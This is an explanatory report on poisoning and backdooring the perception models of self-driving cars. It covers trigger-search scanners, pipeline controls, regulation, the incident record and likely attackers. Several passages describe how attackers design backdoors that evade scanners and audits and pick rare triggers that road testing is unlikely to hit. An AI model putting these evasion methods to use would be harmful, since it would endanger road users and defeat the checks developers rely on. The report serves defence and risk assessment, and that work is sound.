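A developer that downloads a pretrained network cannot inspect its training data, but it can test the network itself. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that make every image x look like that class to the model:

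$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} L\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The mask sets which pixels the pattern replaces (⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel), and the last term penalises large masks. Making a model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the images. If a tiny patch is enough for one target class and no other, the model may have a backdoor.

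TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, tested scanners of this kind. According to Reese and colleagues, it produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and NIST ran the competing scanners on models that the research teams had never seen. The image-classification rounds used traffic signs pasted onto street scenes from Cityscapes, a public driving dataset. The best trigger-search scanners in the first four rounds had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93.

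Other teams looked for unusual statistics in the weights, which is faster and needs no test images. This method worked best on small models when the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. It did much worse on large models.

A scanner for object detectors has to search over which object carries the trigger, which class that object should turn into and which of the many candidate boxes will change. Existing methods such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, although the rules allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built by a Purdue University team, takes a few hundred seconds per model. It first tries to change all the candidate boxes at once, then continues only with those that respond most.

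ODSCAN was 94% accurate on 594 object detectors, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. The team scored 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds. The second round was harder because it was more varied, while the first used only two detector designs and one dataset.

Even clean detectors have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. ODSCAN reports that a search can find patches that fool an unpoisoned detector more than half the time, while the patches the search reconstructs from backdoored detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, and they would matter more outside it, where far fewer than half of all models are likely to have backdoors. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

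Reese and colleagues write that trigger search assumes a small, consistent trigger. ODSCAN looks specifically for flat patches. Finding a trigger such as a bag on a car roof in a LiDAR sweep, or two cars overtaking together, would need a different kind of search. The programme's list of rounds includes no LiDAR detectors. A successful scan gives engineers a pattern to look for in the training data, but removing the backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

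Checks can also run while the car is driving. TRACE, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025, changes the foreground and background of an incoming image several times and measures how much an object detector's confidence varies. Unusually consistent confidence can reveal a trigger. This check needs spare computing time in the car, and the car needs a safe response when the check rejects a frame.

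### Attacks that anticipate the defence

Attackers can design triggers that a particular search will miss. TrojAI included backdoors triggered by a colour filter over the whole image, and a search for small patches is poorly suited to finding them. FeatureRE searches the model's internal features as well as the pixels, and it correctly classified 93% of models as clean or backdoored in tests on standard image collections. Researchers in the TrojAI programme also built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to images close to a triggered one. GRASP defeated searches that refine a candidate trigger step by step, and its backdoor remained effective against other kinds of defence.

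An attacker who knows about SAGE could try to make poisoned images resemble the verified clean ones. Han and colleagues argue that training the feature network on a separate dataset makes this harder.

Dey and Islam gave their attacker the audit's scoring code, and in the dog test the attacker changed only labels that would receive low suspicion scores. The class-average audit, which had protected the model best against an attacker unaware of it, caught 1.4% of these labels. The simpler neighbour audit caught 58.5%. With the same limit on suspicion scores, the attacker could change 579 labels without being flagged by the class-average audit, but only five without being flagged by the neighbour audit.

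Switching to an audit the attacker had not prepared for did not clearly help. In a related test, each audit deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour audit caught 45% of the labels chosen to evade the class-average audit, while the class-average audit caught 28% of them. Attack success rates on the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points.

But evasion also weakened the attack. The backdoors designed to avoid an audit succeeded 14% to 24% of the time after the deletions, down from the original 94.7%, and the deletions caused only four or five points of that drop. An attacker who could also choose the new labels might do better, since this one could choose only which labels to change.

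## Pipeline controls and the standards that ask for them

An attacker who knows how an audit scores data can choose examples that pass it. Process controls are harder to evade this way because they restrict who can add or change data and how much any one source can supply. But many of these controls don't check what the data shows.

### Signatures, hashes and pinned copies

A car can sign each clip during recording, using a private key stored on a chip in the car. The developer's server then rejects any clip that has changed since the car signed it. This would stop an annotation vendor from returning altered images. It would also stop outsiders from uploading invented footage unless they had a genuine car's key.

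A signature proves who recorded a scene, but not that nobody manipulated the scene itself. If an attacker puts a misleading billboard beside a traffic light, a clip of it is still authentic and has a valid signature. Signing also fails if an attacker controls the car's computer before it signs, although a camera that signs its own output would be harder to defeat. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in three other countries, similarly warns that signed records of a file's origin and edits help to establish authenticity but do not show that the content is true.

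Signing each clip with the car's own key would identify the car, which conflicts with a promise like Tesla's not to link clips to vehicles. A group signature could help, since it proves that a genuine car signed the clip without revealing which one. But the developer might then be unable to count how many clips each car sent.

On the server, hashes can protect labels as well as images. Dahme proposes calculating one hash for each example:

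$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, z_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

Here id is the example's name, z its label, h the hashes of its files, and ‖ joins them. Software then hashes these values in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. The training program recalculates the root before it loads the data and stops if it differs from the signed one. Checking one frame against the root of a 20-million-frame dataset takes about 25 hashes.

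NSA also recommends stopping the training run when such a check fails. It advises keeping data in an append-only database, where nobody can overwrite old entries and whoever makes a change signs the new version. If engineers later trace a false label to one worker or one labelling model, they can use this history to find everything else from that source.

Dahme concludes that cryptographic controls are the only reliable defence against both label flips and backdoors. But cryptographic signatures don't detect false labels from a vendor's own staff, and Dahme compares which controls catch which attacks by argument, without testing the controls.

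Hash checks can also miss a picture hidden in an image so that it appears only when software shrinks the image. NSA advises storing every permanently resized image as a new entry, but training software usually resizes images temporarily. The database would therefore hold only the harmless-looking large image, with a correct hash.

Pinning, or using only the exact version the developer inspected, works for pretrained weights as well as public datasets. It keeps out later changes but does not remove any poison already in that version. The NSA suggests asking dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but a supplier that is unaware of a backdoor can honestly sign such a statement.

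### Checking the people who label

In independent double labelling, two people label the same frame without seeing each other's work, and a third person settles any disagreement. A lone saboteur's false label gets through only if the second person makes the same mistake. If three of a vendor's 300 annotators were dishonest and software paired people at random, about one frame in 15,000 would go to two dishonest annotators.

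Automatic labelling can undermine this independence. Two annotators who see the same box drawn by software may both accept it, so at least one of them should start with an unlabelled image. Labelling everything twice doubles the work, so developers have a reason to limit double labelling to a sample or to critical objects such as pedestrians and stop signs.

A developer can also mix in hidden test frames whose correct labels it already knows. If 2% of an annotator's frames are tests, someone who falsifies 40 labels without knowing which frames are tests has a 55% chance of failing at least one. The chance is zero if the attacker falsifies only the labels of stop signs with graffiti and no test frame contains such a sign. A single failure also looks like an ordinary mistake, so the developer would need to examine the annotator's other work before drawing a conclusion.

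Neither method is reliable if the vendor is dishonest, because the vendor could assign both annotators and perhaps identify the test frames. The developer could instead send a sample of its original images to a second vendor and compare the two sets of labels. This works best if the second vendor never sees the first vendor's labels. But all of these checks compare labels with images, so clean-label poisoning and staged scenes can pass them.

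### How much a random review finds

Suppose reviewers check a random share s of all frames and recognise a poisoned frame with probability d. The chance that they find at least one of k poisoned frames is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s\,d)^k$$

The table gives the result when they check 1% of frames.

| Chance of recognising a poisoned frame | 40 poisoned frames | 250 poisoned frames |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 92% |
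| 50% | 18% | 71% |
| 14% | 5% | 30% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row counts every poisoned frame that a reviewer opens. The third row is closer to the study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. The last row could apply to a well-staged road scene, where no individual frame contains anything wrong.

Even if reviewers recognized every poisoned frame they saw, they would have to check 7.2% of frames for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40. In a dataset of 20 million frames, that is about 1.4 million frames, or roughly 24 years of work for one person at two minutes per frame.

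The way reviewers choose frames also affects their chance of seeing a poisoned one. If all 40 poisoned frames come from one scene, reviewing 1% of scenes in full has a 1% chance of including that scene, while reviewing the same number of random frames has a 33% chance of including at least one poisoned frame. If each scene has 40 frames and every frame in one scene is poisoned, checking one frame per scene is certain to include a poisoned frame, but takes 2.5 times the work of a 1% review. A single frame would not reveal a cyclist who vanishes between frames, so reviewers also need to watch some complete clips.

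### Limits on each source

Limiting what each vehicle, place or worker can contribute forces an attacker to use more of them. If a backdoor needs 250 frames and no source may supply more than 20, the attacker needs at least 13 sources. Limits on the size of federated updates work the same way.

The limit should apply within each class as well as to the whole dataset. Twenty frames are a negligible share of a million but 10% of 200 ambulance frames. The developer also has to verify identities, as in federated learning.

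A developer can limit how many clips come from one place even without location records. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes using perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar codes, to find overlap between training and test sets. The same technique might help group clips of one junction, although changes in weather or viewpoint could make it fail. Any such limit also discards legitimate data, and the developer may need more examples of an unusually difficult junction.

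### Comparing each new model with the last

NSA advises retesting a model whenever developers add new data. In staged retraining, a developer adds new data in batches, trains a model after each batch, and compares it with the previous model on fixed footage. The developer then releases the new version to a few cars before the rest. Reporting results separately for each class would expose a failure like the one in Dahme's truck experiment, and adding data in batches would help engineers find its source.

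A backdoor changes the results only if the test footage contains the trigger. A developer would be more likely to find one by running both models on a large amount of recent, unlabelled footage and reviewing the frames where they disagree, especially if the attacker had already placed the trigger on public roads. Comparing only the two latest models would miss a backdoor that both contain, so the developer should also keep an older model for comparison.

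The test footage should come from different places than the training footage. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* cites research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets whose training and test sets often cover the same locations. When researchers separated the locations, mapping models scored much lower. Separate locations would also help keep a planted local pattern, such as billboards beside traffic lights, out of the test footage.

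The NSA suggests that gradual changes in performance probably come from changing conditions, while abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack, but this distinction works poorly for detecting dormant backdoors.

### Which controls cover which channels

In the matrix, "prevents" means a control can keep poison out even if nobody recognises it, "detects" means the control can produce a warning for someone to investigate, and "misses" means it does neither. The entries are based on how the controls work, because no published study appears to have tested the full set in a driving pipeline.

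| Control | Annotation vendor | Road scene | Automatic labeller | Federated vehicle | Public dataset | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing at capture | Prevents altered images; misses false labels | Misses: the recording is genuine | Misses: only the labels are false | Misses: the server receives no footage | Misses: other people's cars recorded it | Misses: the poison is in the weights |
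| Hashes and version history | Prevents edits after delivery; misses earlier ones | Misses: nobody altered a file | Misses: the false label is the original | Misses: the data stays in the car | Prevents altered copies if the published hash is genuine | Prevents altered copies; misses a dishonest supplier |
| Double labelling | Detects a lone saboteur | Misses: both labels are correct | Detects errors if a person labels from scratch | Misses: annotators see no images | Detects false labels if the developer relabels frames | Misses: there are no labels to compare |
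| Hidden test items | Detects false labels if a test shows the trigger | Misses: the annotator is honest | Detects errors if a test shows the trigger | Misses: there is no annotator to test | Misses: the labelling is finished | Misses: there is no annotator to test |
| Second-vendor review | Detects visible errors in the sample | Misses: each clip looks normal | Detects visible errors in the sample | Misses: reviewers see no images | Detects visible errors in the sample | Misses: reviewers cannot read weights |
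| Contribution limits | Prevents one worker from supplying many examples | Prevents repeated staging in one place | Misses: one model labels everything | Prevents one car from dominating a round | Misses: one publisher supplies everything | Misses: one supplier provides all the starting weights |
| Pinned copies | Misses: the labels are new | Misses: the footage is new | Prevents unnoticed replacement of the labeller | Misses: updates are new each round | Prevents later changes; misses existing poison | Prevents later changes; misses existing backdoors |
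| Comparison with the previous model | Detects a backdoor if test footage shows the trigger | Detects it on the same condition | Misses it if the same labeller produced the test answers | Detects general damage; misses most backdoors | Detects a backdoor if test footage shows the trigger | Misses it if both models share the backbone |

Controls on files and annotators do not protect against staged road scenes. In that column, only per-location limits and comparisons between models help, and an attacker could weaken the limits by staging scenes in several towns. If a pretrained model comes from a dishonest supplier and every version uses the same backbone, none of the controls is likely to work. The developer would have to scan the model, retrain it extensively or choose another supplier.

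### Binding rules

The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It applies in countries that have adopted it under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. The United States is not a party to that agreement, so the regulation does not bind developers whose cars operate only there.

A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks during development, production and later use. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each vehicle type, manage risks from suppliers and test its security measures. At least once a year, it must report to the approval authority on new attacks and whether its protections still work. The authority can refuse approval or withdraw the certificate.

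The UNECE regulation does not mention training data. Its list of threats includes staff who abuse their access to servers, compromised parts or supplies, falsified driving data and manipulated sensor readings. Its examples are mostly conventional, such as false mileage or a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. But it requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk", which an authority could reasonably read as covering poisoned data.

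One listed threat is software corrupted before an otherwise secure update, a description that fits a backdoored model well. The matching protection is a secure update procedure, but this would deliver the backdoored model intact to every car.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components. But Article 2 excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the Act amends those laws to require the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing certain new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

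### Voluntary standards and advice

Many manufacturers prepare for Regulation 155 with ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the two as closely matched. But Regulation 155 does not require the standard, and mentions it only in a footnote as an example of what an authority's assessors should know. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity in general and was not written for machine learning.

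ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, deals more directly with the training pipeline. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and safety analysis to verification, validation and maintenance, and has separate sections on field data and on reapproving retrained models. The controls above would fit naturally into this process.

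Its purpose, though, is safety rather than protection from attackers. ISO (2024) defines the scope as risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The specification extends two existing safety standards, and its list of related publications does not include ISO/SAE 21434. ISO also considers the uses of AI too varied to set detailed requirements for, so each project has to make its own case that its system is safe.

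A detector can meet a safety target for how often it fails and still have a backdoor that lets an attacker choose where it fails. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives requirements for a stop-sign detector, including that it must find stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres. A backdoored detector that misses every sign with a certain sticker and 2% of frames showing other signs would still meet this target if signs with the sticker appeared in no more than about 3% of the test frames.

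NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, officially NIST AI 100-2, gives developers a common vocabulary but imposes no duties on them.

The NSA guidance is the most specific about signatures, hashes and data history, but it is also only advice. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators, not carmakers. It acknowledges that reviewers can miss subtle edits and that filtering out malicious data is a "best-effort endeavor".

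NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, but later language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues give little support for relying on dilution.

### Evidence that the controls work

No public evidence shows that any of these rules or standards has prevented poisoning in a driving pipeline. Manufacturers report annually to approval authorities under Regulation 155, which does not require them to publish the results. Authorities also test a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, but such a test would expose a backdoor only if it happened to include the trigger.

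Some controls have stronger evidence behind them than others. Cryptographers have studied hashes and signatures thoroughly, so a developer can rely on them to reveal a changed file, provided the developer's software checks them. It is unknown how often double labelling or a second vendor would catch deliberate sabotage.

A developer could measure how well its checks catch poisoned data by planting harmless test cases in a separate copy of its pipeline, without warning the annotators or reviewers. If the checks caught 150 of 200 planted cases, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That rate would apply only to cases like those planted, so the test would need to include staged scenes and correctly labelled poison as well as missing bounding boxes.

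## Incidents, practitioner surveys and the case for and against a real attack

No public record confirms that anyone has poisoned a self-driving car developer's training data. In its January 2026 EU risk assessment, *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the NIS Cooperation Group knew of no attack aimed directly at the AI systems on board vehicles. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models of any kind.

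TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reports that the security company Upstream counted 494 cyber incidents in the vehicle sector in 2025, and names model poisoning as a new risk. But that total does not show that any of the incidents involved poisoned data. Vectra AI, another security company, describes the threat as no longer theoretical in *Data poisoning*, but found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any survey or analyst report it checked.

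The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no backdoor exists, because a dormant one causes no incident. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a production model contains a backdoor, and a 5% chance that such a backdoor would become public. Hearing of no case should then lower the 10% estimate only to about 9.5%. A backdoor that someone had used on the road would be easier to notice, since it would leave a crash or a strange manoeuvre to investigate. Even then, investigators might attribute the event to an ordinary perception error, and the NIS Cooperation Group expects such attacks to be difficult to prove or attribute.

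### The nearest real events

The closest report to a poisoned annotation batch comes from an anonymous survey. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. One replied that a partner company's labellers felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work, which harmed the models. The respondent named no company or industry and described general damage to the models, with no trigger. Nobody has verified the account.

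In December 2024, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into several releases of Ultralytics, a popular software package for training object detectors. The code did not plant a backdoor in the detectors. Someone with the same access might have been able to change labels as the software loaded them, and hashes of the stored files would not have revealed the change. The NIS Cooperation Group lists a backdoor in a widely used open-source automotive library among its top risks, but it uses "backdoor" to mean hidden access to software, not a fault that a model learns.

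Attackers have also used model-sharing sites. According to Vectra AI, researchers found malware in May 2026 in the model repository that was then top of Hugging Face's trending list. The incident shows that popularity is a poor reason to trust an upload. A scanner can look for malicious code that attacks the computer opening a file, but the same scan would miss a backdoored network, which contains only weights.

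*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, presents four "real-world" cases, none involving driving. Two are research demonstrations: the web-dataset attacks by Carlini and colleagues, and an experiment on predicting drug doses. In the third, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of launch. The fourth is the Russian-linked Pravda network. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

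Tay and Pravda involved real attempts to change what people or AI systems read, but neither used a hidden trigger. Hershkovitz says that Pravda successfully poisons AI training data. His evidence is the links themselves and chatbots' failure to warn users about the network, which does not establish what any model learned from those pages. He also mentions "several recent poisoning incidents" on public model repositories, but for these he cites academic works, including BadNets, rather than incident reports.

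### What practitioners say

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues report that poisoning was those organisations' largest concern. Their own survey covered 139 practitioners, and the two largest groups worked in healthcare (18 people) and IT security (15). About 6% worked in computer vision, and the published list of main sectors does not include the car industry.

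Twenty-four of the 139 participants said they had experienced some circumvention of an AI system. Only five of the descriptions clearly concerned attacks on machine learning, and two of those described poisoning: the labelling sabotage and a vague reference to systems being retrained to give false outputs. Two others mentioned image-recognition errors that had led to dangerous path planning in autonomous vehicles, but these participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey therefore contains no clear report of an attack on a vehicle.

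Accidents can also look like poisoning. One participant described a new model that performed worse than its predecessor because a badly configured filter had left one family of malware over-represented in its training data.

People who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their data (14 answers). Others doubted that anyone would be motivated to attack them (8) or relied on human review (5). The first reason does not rule out attacks by insiders, and it is less convincing for a driving developer, whose cars record public streets and whose labels may come from a vendor.

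The ratings need some caution because Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a software toolbox that defends models against attacks. Participants who knew more about such attacks were more worried by them. Some also rated an invented threat, training data that deletes a model, as a serious concern, though it scored well below the real attacks. When asked an open question about pressing security challenges, before the questionnaire named any attack, participants mentioned poisoning seven times and conventional security problems 35 times.

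Survey answers also depend on how the questions describe poisoning. The questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes it as sending "a bulk of malicious data" to a dataset. A respondent could reasonably dismiss that risk and still be vulnerable to an attack that alters only a few dozen frames.

The best evidence of expert opinion on vehicles comes from the EU assessment. Experts from the member states scored 107 risks and placed 14 at the top, with "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. One of the 14 is that a hostile country changes a driving system during training so that it misbehaves abroad in specific situations. The experts were judging what could happen, and this risk involves a state with influence over the manufacturer rather than a dishonest annotator or an outsider using a billboard.

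Researchers have studied training-data poisoning less than attacks on finished models. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) lists attacks during training and studies of complete systems among the areas that need more work.

### Would a backdoor work in a production car?

An outsider does not know which network a carmaker trains, how the carmaker trains it or which clips it keeps. The selection tests by Zhi and colleagues, and the weaker *Mirage* results on a second detector, suggest that this is a real obstacle. But many simple backdoors work without knowledge of the network, and an employee may know most of these details.

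An attack must also work with a real object seen from a moving car. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (2024) tested this for traffic signs and vehicles, using video from cars and drones with physical triggers in the scene. The usual method of pasting triggers into training images works on classifiers but did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. The paper then introduced Morphing, a poisoning method for detectors that did work with physical objects.

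That result makes many of the digital experiments weaker evidence about real roads. It does not show that a physical backdoor is impractical, since a better method succeeded. Han and colleagues had also activated their lane-detection backdoor with real cones after training on images with cones pasted in. Neither team tested a production car's complete driving software.

Carmakers often retrain their models, which might erase a backdoor. Training a new model from scratch removes a backdoor that exists only in the old model's weights, but poisoned clips left in the dataset could plant the backdoor again. No public evidence shows how quickly a backdoor would fade in a carmaker's retraining cycle.

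LiDAR can expose some tricks that fool a camera, including during automatic labelling. However, Gupta and Passerone describe a run-time attack that adds false LiDAR points in positions consistent with the camera image. It was tested on five models that combine camera and LiDAR data and three that use only LiDAR. A single false label can also train a combined network to give the same wrong answer from both inputs. A separate emergency-braking system with its own training data would give better protection, although it could not correct a misread speed limit.

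**Release testing.** Track tests cover a small part of what a car will encounter on the road. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to standard test dummies but not to pedestrians in different clothing. Newer European rules set requirements for a wider range of conditions and let authorities retest cars already on sale, which makes it harder to pass by preparing for a fixed test.

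Road testing finds a trigger only if the test cars happen to encounter it. If the trigger is a combination of objects that appears once every 10 million miles, a developer that tests a new model for one million miles has about a 10% chance of encountering it. Engineers would then have to recognise that a single odd error was more than a rare mistake. A trigger that appears once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly show up in that test, so the attacker has to choose something uncommon.

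### Simpler attacks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that attacks on a finished model are strictly easier than backdoors because they need no access to its training. Some unpoisoned models also have "natural" backdoors. For example, adding antlers to a picture made one image classifier give a wrong answer.

Researchers have demonstrated many run-time attacks on driving systems. Gupta and Passerone describe one in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. In 2020, according to the NIS Cooperation Group, researchers hid a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement and made a car's autopilot stop in the middle of the road. In 2025, another team showed that LiDAR spoofing was practical from 110 metres away against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. A run-time attack can also stay inactive until triggered, as with some reflective patches that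 leave a sign readable by day and cause errors only when headlights shine on them.

These attacks may be less dependable on commercial cars than on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), presented at the NDSS security conference, tested published attacks on sign-recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they detect a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed it.

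Memory would affect a backdoor as well. Suppose a trigger hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, the car sees the sign in 20 frames, and errors in different frames are independent. The chance that the car misses the sign in every frame is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

By contrast, a trigger that creates a false sign in only 10% of frames would do so at least once in 88% of approaches. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors cluster and a system may need several detections before it accepts a sign. But they show why a per-frame success rate can be a poor guide to what a car will do.

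Run-time attacks can also be expensive and conspicuous. In a University of California, Irvine, policy brief, Chakraborty and Chen describe an attack that needs about $10,000 of equipment, which anyone on the street could see being set up. They therefore consider it less likely in daily life. A backdoor could respond to a cheap, ordinary object, but the attacker would have to do the difficult work earlier, in the training pipeline.

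Ordinary software flaws give attackers more direct control than data poisoning does. In 2015, researchers remotely affected a car's steering and brakes, which led its manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024, another researcher unlocked a Kia and started its engine with only its plate number. An attacker with that kind of access does not have to wait for a car to encounter a trigger. However, manufacturers can usually patch a known software flaw, while removing a backdoor may require finding the poisoned data and retraining the model.

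### What a backdoor would add

The main attraction of an attack is scale, because a carmaker sends the same model to many vehicles and one successful attack can create the same weakness in all of them. A shared fault had wide effects in July 2026, when a firmware error at the Chinese LiDAR maker Hesai disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours, according to the OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). The operators could see that something was wrong, but they would see no such sign of a dormant backdoor.

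Even if every car in a fleet has the same weakness, someone still has to put the trigger in front of each one. A trigger common enough to affect the whole fleet at once would probably appear during testing too, unless it depended on something absent until a chosen date, such as a new symbol on thousands of advertising screens. Sending a secret command to all the cars would require access to their software, and an attacker with that access would need a backdoor less. Poisoned training data therefore seems better suited to a few attacks at chosen places than to attacking a whole fleet at once.

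Poisoned data might also escape notice if it is spread across many clips. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* describes hundreds of workers in one Utah office who review clips, label good and bad driving and report problems to engineers. Each can see only a fraction of the footage, so a pattern could look like unrelated mistakes.

Four former Tesla employees also told Reuters that staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards before public demonstrations. An attacker poisoning clips collected for one route would face the same trade-off as with clips of rare events, because the collection would be smaller but engineers would probably examine it more closely.

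### Who would do it?

Hershkovitz separates employees who act out of grievance from those recruited by a criminal group, rival or foreign service. He expects aggrieved employees to cause obvious damage and recruited ones to plant subtle, lasting faults. The sabotage in the practitioner survey fits his description of aggrieved employees. The table compares possible attackers. The easier alternatives it lists are inferred from the access each attacker would need.

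| Attacker | Possible access | Possible motive | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or annotator | Labels, and in some jobs the training software | Grievance, or payment from someone else | Deleting or leaking data |
| Criminal group | Public models, staged scenes or a bribed worker | Extortion or insurance fraud | Ransomware or theft of customer data |
| Competitor | A shared supplier or a recruited employee | Damaging a rival's reputation | Publicising the rival's real failures |
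| State | Companies under its control, or recruited employees | Sabotage at a chosen time | A malicious software update |

A criminal would struggle to make money from a misread stop sign, but extortion is more plausible and might not require any poisoning. A developer cannot easily prove that a large dataset is clean, so someone with a few stolen clips could claim to have planted a backdoor and demand payment to identify it. Hershkovitz writes that criminal groups already offer poisoning as a service, but he gives no driving example.

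A competitor would face severe legal consequences if anyone traced the attack to it. The trigger would also have to cause a crash that the public blamed on the competitor's rival, and the resulting loss of trust in self-driving cars might hurt other developers.

A state that controls a manufacturer has the widest access but also the most alternatives to poisoning training data. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that manufacturers check the content of their own software updates, so existing rules do not adequately cover an update that is malicious by design. Some manufacturers of other vehicles can already disable them remotely. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer disabled machines stolen during the war in Ukraine, and in 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses.

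A backdoor learned from data would be slower and less certain than a malicious update, but easier to deny. The resulting crash would look like an ordinary perception error, and even an investigator who found the poisoned clips might not be able to tell sabotage from careless labelling. Deniability matters most to a state that wants to avoid retaliation. A state with no influence over the manufacturer would need to recruit someone inside the company or one of its suppliers, and that person would face the same checks as any other insider.
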